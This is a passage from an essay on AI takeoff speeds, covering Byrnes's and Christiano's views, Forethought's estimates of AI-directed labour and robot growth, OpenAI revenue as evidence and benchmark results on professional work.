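Existing language models would make this scenario more abrupt. They can already do so much that a clumsy early version of the new system would attract little money or attention until it could do something they couldn't. Byrnes also doubts that language models would use up the best opportunities first, because a more capable system could find opportunities that they miss. For example, a far more capable trader might find many bargains in a market where today's agents have found every one they can.

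The main evidence for Byrnes's view is the human brain, which let people learn to farm, build computers and fly to the moon without a new brain design for each. This shows that a very general and efficient learner is possible, but not that engineers could take one from the first impressive demonstration to superintelligence in 30 person-years, or that it would fit on one graphics card. Byrnes calls these numbers guesses, and he doesn't argue for his belief that language models will stall.

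One of his examples is also out of date. He used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem with a $1 million prize, to show that a valuable idea can elude people for a long time. Mathematicians proved it with the help of AI in November 2026. The proof fits his point that a long-sought answer can arrive suddenly, but it also makes it harder to assume that existing AI has little room to improve.

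### Directing human hands

If AI becomes better than people at planning before robots can match human hands, the quickest way to build things will be for AI to direct human workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, calls this stage AI-directed human labour. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones. An AI system would watch them work, advise each of them in real time, redesign whole processes and adjust the plans of many crews at once.

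Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They call their work a rough research note and say they are unsure of the numbers.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average firm |
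| More manual workers | about 2 | People move to manual work when AI takes over office work |

Multiplying the factors gives 12, which they round to 10. They support the first factor with American wages, which range from $13 to $26 an hour for labourers. They also allow for the possibility of AI taking workers beyond today's best human performance.

The researcher David Manheim objected that the first factor might be much too low, because it assumes that workers' productivity clusters around the average. Suppose nine bricklayers lay 400 bricks a day and a tenth lays 4,000. The average is 760, so raising everyone to the best one's level would multiply output by more than five. Benjamin Todd, who writes about careers, replied that studies of output usually find no such extremes, even when they measure it objectively. Very unequal output shows up more clearly in elite knowledge work. He granted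 that the studies might miss some differences, such as a worker's effect on team morale.

For bricklaying, Todd's reply seems right, since no one can physically work ten times as fast as another bricklayer. A bigger problem is that an AI system's advice could pass on only some of the difference between workers. It could tell a slow bricklayer where to put the pallet, but it could not give him a faster man's strength or 20 years of practice. The support staff who received a language model's suggestions became about 15% more productive, far short of doubling, though they had a different kind of job and an early tool.

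The second factor may partly overlap with the first, since top firms are probably more productive in part because they hire better workers. They may also own better machines. If our building site has one crane, perfect scheduling can keep it busy all day but can't provide a second crane.

The third factor, the gain from extra workers, can reach 2 only if manual workers make up no more than half the workforce to begin with. If they make up 70%, moving everyone else into manual jobs would raise their number by a factor of only 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7), and the three factors would multiply to 8.6. The gain could be smaller still, because some former office workers would prefer to live on savings or benefits, and those who took manual jobs would need tools.

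The three gains depend on language to different degrees. A system could improve a warehouse's layout from scanner data without using language. Coaching an experienced worker might take only a few set phrases and an arrow on a screen. But a former accountant on his first day with a concrete pump will have questions that set phrases don't cover, and probably some objections. A planner without language could therefore achieve part of the tenfold gain early, but it would be worst at the part that depends on retraining people.

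Forethought says that companies could in principle start using AI to direct workers quickly, because this requires better thinking but no new machines. It says the actual speed would depend on regulation and on how well people adapt. Both could slow it a lot. A law against filming workers all day would remove much of the data, and workers can ignore advice, as Luna's clerk sometimes did. Even if everyone cooperated, there is a limit to how efficiently people can work, so the gain would happen only once.

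A tenfold rise in output could support either side of the takeoff debate, depending on how long it takes. If it took ten years, output would double about every three years, which would pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff if the rest of the economy kept pace. If it took three years, output would double in less than a year. We can't tell from the three factors which is more likely.

### When robots do the lifting

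In Forethought's next stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with plentiful AI to control the robots, the number could at first double in about a year. One of their calculations starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night, doing $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen that time to allow for building new factories, then shorten it because AI would do the design work.

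An AI planner does not have to converse with robots it controls directly, so it would need language to manage physical work only while human workers were cheaper or better than robots. If capable robots arrived before the planner had language, it could do the work without human crews. It would still have to deal with people to get land, permits and raw materials, and with anyone living next to the site.

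### Fluency first, revenue later

Actual AI systems took the route through text, so the model predicts that they became useful gradually, as their competence caught up with their language. Revenue is a rough way to check this. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The table shows OpenAI's "annualized" revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. It combines figures from Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo's *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama*, LexisNexis' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025*, Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

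| Date | OpenAI's annualized revenue |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | $1.6 billion |
| 2024 | $6 billion |
| 2025 | more than $20 billion |
| August 2026 | about to pass $40 billion |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion |

Few companies have ever grown as fast as OpenAI, but its revenue came years after language models became fluent. Even $50 billion in revenue is only about 0.04% of a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. Revenue understates the value of AI, because customers presumably get more out of it than they pay. The figure also covers only OpenAI, and most of what it sells has nothing to do with managing building workers.

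A growing supply of computing power, as well as growing competence, could explain the rise in revenue. OpenAI's finance chief said that revenue had closely followed computing power, which went from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025. Computing power thus grew by a factor of 3.2 and revenue by about 3.3. If customers were waiting for computers, the figures reflect how fast companies can build data centres as much as how fast the models improved. Revenue then stayed flat in October and November 2026, which Forlini links partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and to competition. A customer who switches to a rival's model lowers OpenAI's revenue without making AI any less useful.

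In 2023, Christiano proposed using the whole field's revenue as evidence about takeoff. He expected general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. He supposed that believers in a fast takeoff expected revenue before takeoff to peak between $10 million and $10 trillion, with equal probability for each of the six tenfold steps. Each step that revenue passes without a takeoff rules out a sixth of that probability. At $100 billion, revenue has passed four of the six steps, so the odds should shift towards a slow takeoff by a factor of three. Someone who began at even odds would then put the chance of a slow takeoff at 75%.

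Revenue has probably reached that mark. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries The Wall Street Journal's reporting, says OpenAI earns less than its rival Anthropic, so the two together should take in more than $100 billion a year.

Byrnes rejected the calculation when Christiano proposed it. He said his theory concerns a kind of AI that does not exist yet and makes no prediction about sales of language models, just as the conservation of energy makes no prediction about how fast tritium decays. He added that the first billion dollars was no surprise, because people had known for decades that software could take over part of the translation business.

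Byrnes is right that Christiano chose the even spread over six steps. But if revenue had stalled at $1 billion, that would have counted against Christiano's theory and not Byrnes's, so the growth since then somewhat supports Christiano, though a factor of three is probably too generous. Revenue would still have to grow more than a hundredfold to get from $100 billion to tens of trillions, and the two views differ most over that range.

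### What lagged behind language

Tests of professional work show more directly what fluent models still can't do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models met the standard the group sets for its employees. Everyone there works at a computer and the models write excellent English, so neither limits in robotics nor poor grammar can explain the result.

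Scores vary enormously with the kind of test. Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*, a Polish report on the November models, lists these results for GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Test | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional assignments with several steps | 78.3% |
| AutomationBench | Business processes | 52.4% |
| Harvey LAB-AA | Legal work | 15% |

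Scoring rules explain part of the gap. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the first score gives partial credit, but legal work passes only if it meets every requirement, and it scores zero if it contains a single invented citation.

The amount of help in the instructions also matters. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of professional tasks, puts all the information the model needs into the prompt. Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on the follow-up version, GDPval v2. A model can do well on a test like the original and still be a poor employee, because a large part of most jobs is finding out what one needs to know. Mona, for example, wrote good orders but had not asked about the kitchen they were for.

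GDPx, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, requires models to find the information themselves. In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored 0% in finance and in law. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced the test on 2 November, when the best model scored 12% overall. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by 26 November. Kan and colleagues chose tasks from fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most, such as chip design and biology, so the low scores don't measure how well models do office work in general.

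Low scores on strict tests also don't mean models are far from useful. Suppose a legal memo has 20 requirements and a model meets each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will produce a perfect memo only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If it improves to 97% on each requirement, it will produce one 54% of the time. A client who pays only for perfect memos would see the model go from nearly useless to fairly useful after a modest improvement. Systems that learned language first can therefore still make sudden gains on long jobs, which include most jobs on a building site, where each mistake can spoil the next day's work.
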